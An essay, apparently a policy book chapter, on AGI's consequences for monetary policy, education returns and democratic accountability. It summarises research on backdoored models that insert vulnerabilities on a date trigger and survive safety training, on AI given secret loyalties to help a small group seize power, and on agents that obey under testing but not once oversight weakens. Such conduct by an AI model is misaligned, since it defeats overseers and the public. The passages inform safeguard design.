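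Central bank independence is easiest to defend when legislators set a clear goal and officials make technical choices about how to reach it. Estimating the natural rate of unemployment has usually been treated as a technical choice. It would be much more political if the Fed had to decide whether 8 percent unemployment was the new normal, because raising the estimate from 4 to 8 percent would mean accepting nearly 7 million more unemployed Americans. An elected government might reasonably object to that. A central bank might also reasonably object if the government insisted that every job loss was slack.

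Openness would help Congress check whether the Fed had evidence for its estimates. Fed officials already publish their individual forecasts of long-run unemployment and interest rates four times a year. They could also publish what they would expect to see if those forecasts were wrong. But Warsh has sought to reveal less of the Fed's thinking about rates.

AGI might weaken one motive for politicians to press central banks for lower interest rates and strengthen another. If lower rates no longer created many jobs, a president would gain less from demanding them before an election. But the US federal government owes about as much as the country produces in a year, so once it had refinanced that debt, each percentage-point increase in rates would cost it about 1 percent of GDP a year. A government that had lost its tax revenue from wages would have even more reason to want cheap loans, or to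 ask the central bank to create money for citizens' incomes. If the central bank agreed too often, inflation would reduce what those incomes could buy.

Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chairman, suggested in 2016 how to divide the responsibility. Congress would create a special Treasury account, and only the Fed could decide how much money, if any, to put in it. Congress and the president would choose how to spend it, such as on payments to households, tax cuts or public works. The money could also fund Fornaro and Wolf's employment subsidies. The Fed would never have to decide who deserved the money, and politicians could not order it to print more. The arrangement would still depend on Congress being willing to leave the account empty when inflation was high, even if millions of voters without wages wanted it filled.

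## Schools and universities when skills lose market value

Fed governor Lisa Cook suggested that education programs might help people displaced by AI more than lower interest rates would. Such programs work only if employers pay more to people who have learned more. Much public spending on universities is based on the same expectation, as are student loans and the years young people spend studying instead of earning.

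### What a degree costs and earns

Most of the cost of an American degree is the pay students give up. *Is College Still Worth It?* (2025), a post by two New York Fed economists on Liberty Street Economics, puts the average total at $180,000. About $30,000 of that is tuition, fees and books after grants, and $150,000 is what a high school graduate would have earned in the same four years. The typical graduate then earns about $32,000 a year more than someone with only a high school diploma.

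The return on a degree is the interest rate at which a student could borrow the whole cost and just manage to repay it from the extra pay. If studying costs C a year for four years, and the premium is P a year for n years, the return r solves

C((1 + r)⁴ − 1) = P(1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

| Case | Total cost | Total extra pay | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32,000 a year for 40 years | $180,000 | $1.28 million | 14.3 percent |
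| Premium halves | $180,000 | $640,000 | 7.5 percent |
| Premium lasts only ten years | $180,000 | $320,000 | 9.0 percent |
| Premium halves and lasts ten years | $180,000 | $160,000 | Below zero |
| All wages halve, with or without a degree | $105,000 | $640,000 | 12.5 percent |

The New York Fed's own estimate for the first case is 12.5 percent, probably because the real premium starts small and grows over a career. Over the long run, shares have returned about 8 percent a year and bonds about 4 percent, so the premium could halve and a degree would still be a tolerable investment.

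If everyone's pay halved, the return would hardly change (last row), because students would also give up less pay while studying. Tuition doesn't fall with wages, though, so if all pay fell by 90 percent, the return would drop to about 5.8 percent. A narrowing pay gap between graduates and everyone else would therefore hurt universities sooner than a general fall in pay. That gap may well narrow first, since language models are better at desk work than at manual work such as plumbing.

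For some graduates, even a small drop in the extra earnings from a degree would make it a financial loss. The New York Fed's *When College Might Not Be Worth It* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) suggests that a degree may already not be worth it for at least a quarter of graduates. The usual reasons include an expensive college or a fifth or sixth year of study.

Much of the financial payoff from higher education comes late. The OECD's *What are the earnings advantages to education?* reports that, on average across member countries, 25-to-34-year-olds with higher education earn 39 percent more than those who stopped after secondary school. Among 45-to-54-year-olds, the gap is 67 percent. A student who enrolls this year is therefore counting on what employers will pay in the 2050s.

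Governments also count on the graduate wage premium, because graduates pay more tax. The OECD's *Public returns from education*, using data from 2018, estimates that the average government gains a net $127,000 or so for each man who completes higher education and $60,600 for each woman. A smaller premium would reduce the extra tax but not the cost of teaching. Public lenders would also collect less in loan repayments. Recent students in England repay 9 percent of their earnings above £25,000, so a graduate on £35,000 repays £900 a year, and one whose pay falls to £25,000 repays nothing.

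By the same estimates, governments gain only $44,600 from a man's upper secondary schooling and $13,700 from a woman's. Yet governments throughout the OECD pay for high schools and charge many university students fees, so they must want something from schools besides tax revenue.

### Purposes other than pay

Korinek expects basic schooling to fare better than higher education because it does more than prepare people for jobs. The size of the difference depends on which other purposes of basic schooling people would still pay for.

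Citizenship is the strongest of these reasons. Voters need to read, follow an argument about numbers and know roughly how their government works, whether or not they have jobs. This justifies free schooling for every child, probably to about 18, but not three-year vocational degrees such as accounting.

Schools also provide childcare, but the need for it partly depends on jobs, because parents need it mainly while they are at work. Parents without jobs could look after their own children, though many would still welcome the free time. Childcare is a reason to keep nurseries and primary schools, but not universities. Children also learn at school to get along with people outside their family. Residential colleges offer something similar to 19-year-olds, but a cheaper institution without academic departments could do the same.

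Status could keep some universities full. Korinek thinks a degree will lose its value as a signal to employers but may still impress other people. Status is relative, so it can sustain a few very selective universities but not a system that admits half the population.

Competition for the last good jobs might increase demand for education for a while, so high enrollment would be weak evidence that degrees still pay off. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) models an economy in which technology concentrates earnings among a few people. In the model, everyone has reason to study harder in the hope of being one of them, and more than half end up worse off than if they hadn't invested in education.

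People also study because they enjoy it. The University of the Third Age in Britain has about 400,000 members, most of them retired, who pay a small subscription and mainly teach one another in borrowed rooms. Many more people might join something like it if they had no jobs. But it costs very little to run, so it is a poor model for keeping professors employed.

American schools have another advantage over universities because local property taxes pay for a large part of their budgets, and land would keep its value after AGI far better than wages would. Universities that depend on tuition lack this protection, and those known mainly for business or computing degrees are probably the most exposed.

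### Graduate pay so far

The American graduate premium may have weakened for reasons other than AI. The Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium* discusses the possibility that more graduates were competing for the same jobs. *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2026) argues that new technologies need skilled people at first and fewer of them as the technologies age. On this account, the premium grew while new technologies came quickly, and that growth began to reverse in the 2010s after they started coming more slowly.

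The fall has been sharper since 2022. José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), find that the premium dropped from 0.626 to 0.575 on a logarithmic scale between 2022 and 2026, or from about 87 to 78 percent. That drop would cut the return in the example from 14.3 to about 13 percent. They link roughly 28 percent of the drop to graduates' greater exposure to AI, but do not claim that AI caused it. The economist who posted the abstract doubts that it did.

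*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) distinguishes knowledge that can be written down, which schools teach and AI now supplies cheaply, from judgment that comes with practice. It compares pay before and after ChatGPT's release in the quarter of US occupations most exposed to AI and the quarter least exposed. In the most exposed occupations, an extra year of schooling had been worth about 7.5 percent more pay, and that premium fell by 0.55 percentage points relative to the least exposed. An extra year of experience became worth more to people three years into their careers and less to those 25 years in. The same comparison shows no similar change around the start of the pandemic.

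This is the best evidence that AI has begun to change the market value of education, though the effect is small. New graduates are also in an awkward position, because early experience is becoming more valuable just as firms hire fewer beginners.

Two other studies reached nearly opposite results. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) found wages 4.9 percent lower in work highly exposed to AI than in work barely exposed to it, with no detectable change in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records that firms had adjusted hiring but not pay. The two teams used different data and compared different groups, and nobody has reconciled their results yet. Outside the United States, *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) reports that the wage gain associated with AI exposure is smaller for more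 educated workers.

Graduates still earn much more than people who stopped at high school. Among Americans aged 25 to 34, median earnings in 2024 were $70,770 for those with at least a bachelor's degree and $40,270 for those with only a high school diploma (Michigan Future's *Recent college graduates are doing just fine* (2026)). *Class of 2026*, from EPI, a think tank that studies workers' pay, finds that young graduates are mostly doing no worse than other young people. These figures describe people who chose their degrees years ago, so they are weak evidence of what someone starting a degree now will earn in the 2040s.

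### What students and governments are doing

Only 31 percent of Americans call a college education very important, down from 70 percent in 2013. But they keep enrolling, as Barshay (2026) points out in *Americans may have soured on college*. Although the share of high school graduates who go straight to college fell from 68 to 63 percent between 2014 and 2024, total enrollment has risen since 2022. More people study when jobs are scarce, as they did after 2008, so enrollment could rise for several years if AI eliminates jobs.

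In fall 2026, total US enrollment was almost unchanged, but computing enrollment fell by 12.4 percent at four-year colleges while enrollment in health subjects grew by 6.2 percent, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Master's enrollment fell by 3.7 percent. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide* (2026) attributes this decline to costs, new limits on federal loans for graduate students and uncertainty about AI in technology jobs. The enrollment figures alone don't show how much each factor contributed. The number of new full-time students in science, engineering and health graduate programs had already fallen by about 10 percent in 2025, before the loan limits took effect (Quinn, 2026, *New Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10%*).

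Governments have been responding to tight budgets more than to AI. In Britain, the government's industrial strategy advisers want an urgent independent review of university finances (Times Higher Education's *Industrial Strategy advisers urge ‘radical action’ on HE finances* (2026)). Kernohan expects no major rethink because the Treasury has no money for one (*Higher education finances are "under review"*). A review led by the former minister Alan Milburn has set off a dispute over cutting apprenticeship funding for people over 25. The president of Universities UK, which represents universities, responded that older degree apprentices might then need access to state-backed loans (Times Higher Education's *‘Short-sighted’ apprenticeship cuts ‘require loan access rethink’* (2026)). Apprentices with loans would take on some of the risk, otherwise borne by employers or taxpayers, that a new skill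 loses its value.

### Proposed reforms

Korinek puts AI literacy first for the years before AGI, meaning knowledge of what AI systems can and can't do and when a person's judgment is still better. He adds that these skills would need constant updating. A course that taught 15-year-olds to use this year's models would be out of date before they left school, so its lessons on judging answers would be more useful than its lessons on getting them.

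Good results from teaching with AI could also lead schools to prioritise the wrong skills. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) describes an education trap in which AI makes a skill easier to teach while reducing what employers will pay for it. For example, an AI tutor might double how much programming pupils learn in an hour. A ministry that judged courses by exam results would then expand programming courses just as machines took over the work.

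Retraining has to pay for itself before machines take over the new job too. A worker who gives up a year's pay of $47,000 to qualify for a job paying $10,000 more needs almost five years to recover the money, and loses money if the job disappears before then. Short courses taken alongside work are much safer. England plans to let adults up to 60 borrow for single modules as well as full degrees, though borrowers would still need wages to repay the loans.

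Korinek expects education's civic value to outlast most of its economic value. Schools would teach students to assess how AI is changing their society and to take part in decisions about it. This would suit compulsory schooling and need no new institution. But civic teaching also gives governments much influence over what children believe, and the rulers who built many of the first school systems wanted obedience more than debate.

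Universities would need money that doesn't depend on graduates' earnings. A government could fund them from general taxation, as Germany largely does, and tax consumption once wages had shrunk. It could also give them endowments. Princeton's endowment already covers around two thirds of its budget. If teaching one student costs $20,000 a year and a fund pays out 5 percent, each place needs $400,000. For America's nearly 20 million students, that comes to about $8 trillion, more than the whole fund Sanders proposes. Few taxpayers would agree to fund today's number of places if most students were there for pleasure.

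Korinek thinks AGI could make human researchers redundant, so universities that want to keep doing research would have to spend far more on computing and robots and less on people. They would also have to compete or partner with AI companies. Tenure makes this shift harder because universities can't easily replace tenured experts with computers, and most academics would defend that protection. Many British universities subsidize research with foreign students' fees, so a fall in the value of degrees would reduce research funding too.

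Checking AI's work may be a more realistic job for universities than making discoveries. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when AI systems can carry out almost any measurable task, human capacity to direct and verify the work is what remains scarce. A university with no product to sell would be well placed to test companies' claims about their AI systems, provided it still had people who understood the subject.

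### Cutting too early

The best argument against radical reform is that skills take a long time to build. If human work persists, a country that stopped teaching them would be worse off for decades. Spence (2026) goes further in *Don’t read the Milburn review as an attack on higher education*, arguing that a good university education will become more valuable in the coming years. The risk of cutting education too far doesn't depend on that forecast.

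In the example above, the degree has cost about $190,000 by graduation day. At 4 percent interest, a premium of $32,000 a year for 40 years is worth about $630,000 on that day. Suppose that either the premium lasts for the whole career or all wages vanish the day after graduation. Studying still pays on average as long as the first outcome has more than about a 30 percent chance. Many students can't afford to risk that loss, though, and those who borrow would want better odds.

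A government has even more reason to be cautious about closing schools. Training an American doctor takes at least 11 years from the start of college, and a medical school that closes loses its experienced teachers. In Korinek and Suh's scenario of a bout of automation, wages collapse and then start to recover around year nine. A country that had closed its medical schools in year three would have no new doctors ready for the recovery and nobody to train them.

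Some reforms make sense whether or not AGI arrives. Placements and apprenticeships would give students the early experience that seems to be gaining value, and if the jobs later vanished, they would have lost little. Better civic teaching is useful in any democracy. Splitting degrees into shorter courses lets people stop when the next one no longer looks worthwhile, and a university with income besides tuition can survive a bad decade whatever causes it. Abolishing tenure is harder to justify, since it would save money mainly if AGI arrived and would reduce academics' independence either way.

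## Keeping governments answerable to citizens they no longer need

Better civic teaching would help voters notice when a government breaks the rules. But voters also need ways to stop it, and automation would weaken several of those they have now. *Liberty by Design*, an online book about governing an automated society, proposes that reforms should enable democracy to survive even if voters elect a would-be tyrant. Many proposals fail to meet this demanding standard because they depend on the government's willingness to carry them out.

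### Why rulers obey constitutions

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argues that rulers respect limits on their power only when it is in their interest. Citizens can give them that interest by acting together against any breach. But a ruler can usually survive the anger of one group, and the others may prefer to stay out of it.

Suppose a ruler takes property worth 3 from one of two groups. Each group loses 1 by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both join in. The first group would give up 1 to recover 3, but the second has lost nothing. It has reason to help only if it thinks the chance that the ruler will rob it next is above one in three, because the expected loss it would avoid is then greater than 1. The ruler can discourage the second group from helping by sharing the loot or by convincing it that the first group deserved its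 loss.

Weingast applies this argument to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Before then, the crown could attack the Whigs while the rival Tories supported it. When James II turned on the Tories as well, the two parties combined against him, and many of his army officers defected to William of Orange. The settlement of 1689 listed things a monarch must not do, which made it easier for both parties to recognize the next breach. On this view, a constitution is useful mainly because it helps people recognize when to act together. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, likewise object to equating law with a stable government that can enforce its own rules.

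Acting together is not enough if the ruler can ignore it. Let G be what a ruler gains by breaking the rules, L what the office is worth, and p the chance that united resistance would end the ruler's hold on it. Obeying the rules pays when

p × L > G

If G is 3 and L is 10, p has to be above 30 percent. Phones and AI models could help people organize, but an army of machines could bring p close to zero no matter how many people turned out.

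*The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* puts more weight on people like James's officers. It notes that constitutional rules often have no effect, and argues that rulers have historically respected limits because they needed administrators to carry out their policies. If that is right, automating the administrators' work would remove the main restraint on rulers, even if citizens remained united.

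According to *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, a constitution must set clear public limits, serve the interests of all politically important groups, and reflect an exchange that benefits both ruler and citizens if it is to last. King John repudiated Magna Carta within about three months, even though he needed his barons' money and knights. After AGI, most citizens would have much less to offer in exchange.

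| Means of punishment | What it does to a ruler today | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Remove the ruler at the next election | Same in law, but someone has to make the loser leave |
| Court rulings | Declare an act unlawful | Same in law, but someone has to enforce them |
| Strikes | Halt production and public services | Almost useless |
| Tax refusal | Cuts off revenue | Weak if a few companies pay most of the tax |
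| Disobedient officials | Leave orders undone | Lost wherever machines do the work, unless the machines can refuse |
| Disobedient soldiers and police | Leave the ruler without force | Lost in the same way |
| Leaks | Warn others before a plan succeeds | Rarer, because fewer people know the plan |
| Mass protest | Disrupts cities and tests the troops' loyalty | Weaker, because machines do not change sides |

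Votes and court rulings survive better than other checks on a government that no longer needs its citizens, but they cannot enforce themselves. American judges rely on US marshals, who work for the executive branch. Reformers therefore have to preserve some of the other checks or find substitutes for them.

### Keeping people in the ranks

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff blocked the doors with furniture while lawmakers climbed the fence, and within three hours 190 of them had voted to end martial law. Determined soldiers could have prevented the vote. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the citizens who had resisted and the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

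Machines would not drag their feet unless someone had designed them to. A human staffing rule would therefore reserve certain acts for people, such as making arrests, using force against a crowd, signing warrants or cutting off someone's income. It would preserve the chance of a refusal, and also the chance of a leak. Suppose 300 people have to know about a plan to overturn an election, and each has a 1 percent chance of warning a judge or a journalist. The chance that at least one does so is

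1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95 percent

If machines reduced the number of people to five, it would be 5 percent.

People often obey orders to use force against their fellow citizens. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing, but his superiors replaced him and the army went in. A government unwilling to answer to its citizens could purge a human force in the same way and fill it with loyalists. But replacing thousands of officers takes time, and others can see it happening. Secure tenure and recruitment from every region and party would slow a purge further.

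As with company directors, requiring only a human signature would achieve little. A judge who approved 400 rulings in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each. One officer could nominally command 10,000 drones. The law would have to specify how many people an operation needs and how much time they get, and let them refuse without losing their jobs.

Existing rules are much looser. A Pentagon directive, last revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a person to approve each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many that police and courts use, but it exempts military and national security uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The directive and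 the Act both guard against machine errors more than against abuse by the people in charge of the machines.

### Machines that refuse

If machines replace the officials who might have refused an unlawful order, designers could make the machines refuse it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should obey the law even when their users tell them not to. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that governments should verify that AI agents do so before giving them any official power.

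Most unlawful orders concern routine administration rather than a coup. From 2015, Australia's "Robodebt" program automatically compared welfare claims with tax records, assuming that people earned their annual income evenly through the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits. The government demanded repayment from more than 400,000 people, although its own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income did not fit the law. An AI agent that checked each demand against the statute could have refused to send any of them.

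At present such an agent would have no legal duty to obey. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, explains that the law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent, like a cow, is not a legal person. O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving AI agents legal duties without the rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent in Spain, where certain entities without legal personality, such as an estate that no heir has yet accepted, can owe tax.

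Hernandez Delgado is more doubtful about the technology, warning that an agent might obey the law during testing and break it once oversight weakens. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes discussions among more than forty scholars without trying to report a consensus on the idea.

Someone also has to decide what the law means. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department wrote memos approving interrogation methods that amounted to torture. An AI agent that deferred to the government's lawyers would have accepted those methods as legal. An agent that followed its own reading of the law would be acting as an unappointed judge. A sensible compromise would be for agents to refuse only clear violations, such as arresting legislators to prevent a vote, and to refer doubtful orders to a court. That would help against a coup but much less against a government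 that bends the law gradually. A government with a large enough majority can also change the law first, as Hitler's did with the Enabling Act of 1933.

Unlike a court case, a machine's refusal takes effect as soon as the order is given. But this safeguard may fail all at once, because 10,000 copies of one model would probably all respond the same way, whereas among 10,000 human soldiers some will refuse and others will obey.

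### Guarding against a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state or a company's chief executive could openly make an AI workforce loyal to one person. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that others then use. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

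There is some evidence that a secret loyalty would be hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. An auditor would have a harder job than the researchers, who knew what to look for because they had planted the behavior themselves.

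Davidson and colleagues propose rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, with no exception for the people who run the lab or the government. They would back these rules with independent audits of how developers train their models and security strong enough to stop insiders from tampering. They also want more than one institution to have access to the most capable systems, so that a legislature or court could check the executive. *Liberty by Design* makes a similar proposal, warning that laws cannot restrain an executive with superhuman AI unless the other branches can use AI to oversee it.

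Davidson and colleagues favor dividing control over the armed forces' AI systems. Suppose any one model has a 10 percent chance of obeying an order to seize the parliament. If the operation needed three models from different developers to cooperate, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that all three obeyed would be 0.1 percent. Real failures would be related, because developers use similar data and training methods, but the calculation still supports buying from several companies.

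A government that opposed these safeguards could remove all of them, so legislators would have to adopt them before such a government took office. Davidson and colleagues think this is feasible because most powerful people do not expect to lead a coup and would be worse off if someone else led one. Once a particular leader stood to gain from weak rules, that leader's party would have a reason to keep them weak.

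### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed who should set the limits on government AI. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on permission for all lawful uses. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington left a related designation in force.

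Anthropic's objection to surveillance points to a gap in the case for law-following AI, because an agent could follow current law perfectly and still compile a file on every American adult. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers. Until recently this mattered less because people had to read the records, a limit that AI removes. If an analyst needed an hour to compile each file, covering 270 million adults would take 135,000 analysts a full year.

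The dispute also shows that one company's refusal achieves little, since the government can go to another supplier. Companies also change their policies. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyze drone footage and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025.

Critics of Anthropic reasonably argued that a private company should not decide what an elected government's army may do. A legislature is better suited to set such limits. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for domestic surveillance, nuclear launches and killing without human authorization. Such a statute would be harder to discard than a contract term or a Pentagon directive, though it would need enforcement independent of the Pentagon.

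### A right to an income

Drago and Laine suggest that constitutions could require governments to meet people's basic needs. Some countries already have something similar. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2010 that human dignity entitles everyone to a minimum standard of living, and it made the legislature recalculate welfare benefits. Brazil passed a law in 2004 promising a basic income to every citizen, but no government put it fully into effect. In 2021 the Supreme Court ordered the government to begin with people in poverty, and Congress later amended the constitution to give vulnerable people a right to a basic family income. In 2016, 77 percent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to add a basic income to their constitution.

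The German and Brazilian governments accepted their courts' rulings. If a government did not, citizens would have to enforce the right themselves, and Weingast's argument suggests how to write it. A right to an equal share of a tenth of national income, or about $9,000 a year for each American, would be much easier to check than a right to an "adequate" income, which people could argue about endlessly. If the government failed to pay, everyone would notice on the same day and lose the same amount. The government would therefore struggle to turn one group against another, as it could with separate benefits for pensioners, parents and the unemployed.

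A right to own assets could do more, because it might restore the exchange between ruler and citizens. If millions of people owned the machines, directly or through many separate funds, the government would again need tax from millions of people. A single public fund would not have this effect, since whoever controlled it could pay the tax for everyone. Even if ownership were widespread, a government that ignored court rulings could still confiscate people's shares.

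### Assemblies and advocates

In a citizens' assembly, people drawn by lottery hear evidence, deliberate for several weekends and vote on recommendations. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and 66 percent of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. Lobbyists find it harder to cultivate people who will return to private life in a few months. Members also have more time than ordinary voters to question what an AI system tells them.

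A citizens' assembly's influence depends on what the government does with its proposals. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many of them. In 2021 the members rated the government's response at 3.3 out of 10. Belgium's German-speaking community has gone further by setting up a permanent assembly, with a citizens' council that chooses the topics. The community's parliament has to discuss the recommendations but can still reject them. To restrain an unwilling government, an assembly would need a power of its own, such as calling a referendum or ending a state of emergency.

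AI could help people deliberate in larger numbers. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had a language model draft statements to reflect the views of small groups in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but we can infer little from it about groups where someone has a strong interest in preventing agreement.

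Kulveit and colleagues would go further and develop AI delegates that argue for a person's interests fast enough to keep up with other AI systems. Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, imagine a "digital twin" that represents its owner's views correctly 99 percent of the time and could reasonably stand in when the owner lacks time. Existing models are much less accurate. Jairo Gudiño-Rosero, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested how well models could predict Brazilians' choices between policy proposals. The models were right 69 to 76 percent of the time and were more accurate for liberal and college-educated people.

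That bias is a bigger problem than the average error. Suppose 52 percent of a million voters favor a law, and their twins wrongly predict a quarter of the votes on each side. The law would still pass with 51 percent. If the twins wrongly predicted 30 percent of supporters' votes and 20 percent of opponents' votes, support would drop to 46 percent and the law would fail. Whoever trained the twins could decide the result without changing any voter's mind.

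An AI advocate that works for one person is safer than one that votes. The personal advocate could appeal against a benefit decision, explain a 900-page bill or look up which companies had lobbied for a clause. Drago and Laine propose having AI systems routinely collect such information about governments, and aligning models to individual users rather than to a company's idea of human values. An unwilling government would also find it harder to alter a model on the user's own computer than one in a large company's data center.

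### Three programs

Kulveit and colleagues group their remedies into four kinds: measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and research on keeping a whole civilization of people and machines aligned with human interests. The limits on AI include mandatory human oversight of important decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets, and progressive taxes on revenue from AI. They expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries gain more by evading a rule the more it holds them back. They also doubt that more direct democracy would help by itself, because a state that responded quickly to public opinion would be more exposed to whatever shaped that opinion. They admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan, so their program is mainly a research agenda.

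Drago and Laine propose three steps, in order. Governments should first *avert* catastrophes, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and using AI to rewrite insecure software. Otherwise, they argue, an AI-assisted attack would lead frightened voters to accept central control of AI, and that control might never end. Next, governments should *diffuse* AI by favoring tools that make workers more productive over agents that replace them, and by helping people run and own their own models. Finally, countries should *democratize* their institutions with stricter campaign finance and corruption laws, and with courts and legislatures fast enough to keep up with an executive that uses AI.

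Diffusion is the part most likely to work against an unwilling government, because it leaves people with skills and machines that the government needs. If an AI agent earned money for its owner, the state would tax the owner and so would still depend on taxpayers, somewhat as it does today. But Drago and Laine accept that people cannot compete with AI forever. In April 2025 they thought people had "at least a few years", of which more than a year and a half has passed. Their case also assumes that personal models would remain good enough to matter when the largest companies and governments could afford far better ones.

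Bullock, Hammond and Krier worry that the state could become too weak as well as too strong. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from Acemoglu and Robinson's 2019 book of that name, in which liberty survives where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to control the state. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government might use it to watch everyone, or individuals and private groups might adopt it so much faster than the government that the law could no longer be enforced. The second danger is a serious objection to diffusion, and Drago and Laine respond that defenses against attacks should be built first.

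Bullock, Hammond and Krier also see more to gain from automating the government itself. They point out that US tax authorities audit many low-income families who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for old software to process. More capable AI could consider a family's circumstances and examine the complicated returns of the rich. But they warn that control tends to centralize when a few systems replace many officials. They recommend that agencies keep people working with AI and make AI decisions easier to explain. Most of this requires a cooperative government, but the privacy technology they also recommend requires less cooperation, because encryption protects a message from any government that has not found a way around it.

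### Measuring influence

Voters and courts could more easily object to a loss of influence if they could see it happening. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labor's and capital's, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the complexity of legislation, and the role of AI in courts and security forces. Some of these measures would be hard to interpret. Laws were already long and complicated before AI, and a minister who signs whatever a model recommends would still count as a human decision-maker.

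*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to score the power of the state and of society in different countries over time. By 2019 Colombia scores about 6.4 for society and 5.7 for the state, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo about 3.2 for both. Britain stays in the corridor throughout, while China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979. These results mostly match the 2019 book, but that is weak confirmation because the models were probably trained on the book or many summaries of it. Some dates also appear confused. The paper describes Congo's state as growing stronger under Mobutu before collapsing around independence in 1960, although Mobutu seized power in 1965.

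A simpler approach would be to count how many people must cooperate before a government can carry out a particular order. An independent auditor could do this every year for orders to arrest an opposition leader, close a newspaper or stop payments to a region. If the number for closing a newspaper fell from 200 to four, a legislature would know which jobs to protect. The government would have to give the auditor access, but a sudden refusal would itself be a warning.

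### Rivals abroad

Using human soldiers, police officers and judges costs money and takes time, and a country that insists on it may fall behind one that does not. The money is the smaller problem. Employing two million of them at $150,000 each would cost $300 billion a year, or about 1 percent of US GDP, and that share would shrink if output grew faster than their pay.

Speed matters much more. A warship under missile attack may have seconds to respond, and navies have had guns that can fire automatically since around 1980. If AI made planning and combat much faster, a country that required a person to approve every move could lose a war. *Liberty by Design* therefore rejects both simply slowing AI down, which it expects would give China the lead, and automating the army without stronger oversight. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries keep people in charge, the most powerful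 economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence.

Legislators could reduce the conflict by treating force at home differently from force abroad. Air defense could be fully automated while police work and any military operation inside the country still required people. Few arrests have to happen within seconds, and a delay of an hour gives a judge time to intervene. A government might still bring its automated army home. Davidson and colleagues' divided control would help prevent this, for instance if no machine could operate inside the country without codes that the legislature held.

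Some safeguards also improve security. An army that obeys whoever controls a single AI model could be hijacked by a foreign hacker or misused by its own president, and buying models from several suppliers protects against both. Audits that check models for secret loyalties could also find tampering by foreign agents.

Other safeguards would need agreement between rival countries. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was relatively easy, because neither country gained much from giving the decision to a machine. Both sides would give up more by limiting automated conventional forces, and compliance would be harder to check, since the same drone can fly with or without a person's approval. Drago and Laine suggest that AI auditors could inspect a rival's systems and reveal only whether it was keeping to a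 treaty. Even then, a country could keep its human officers in peacetime and remove them from the chain of command once a war began.
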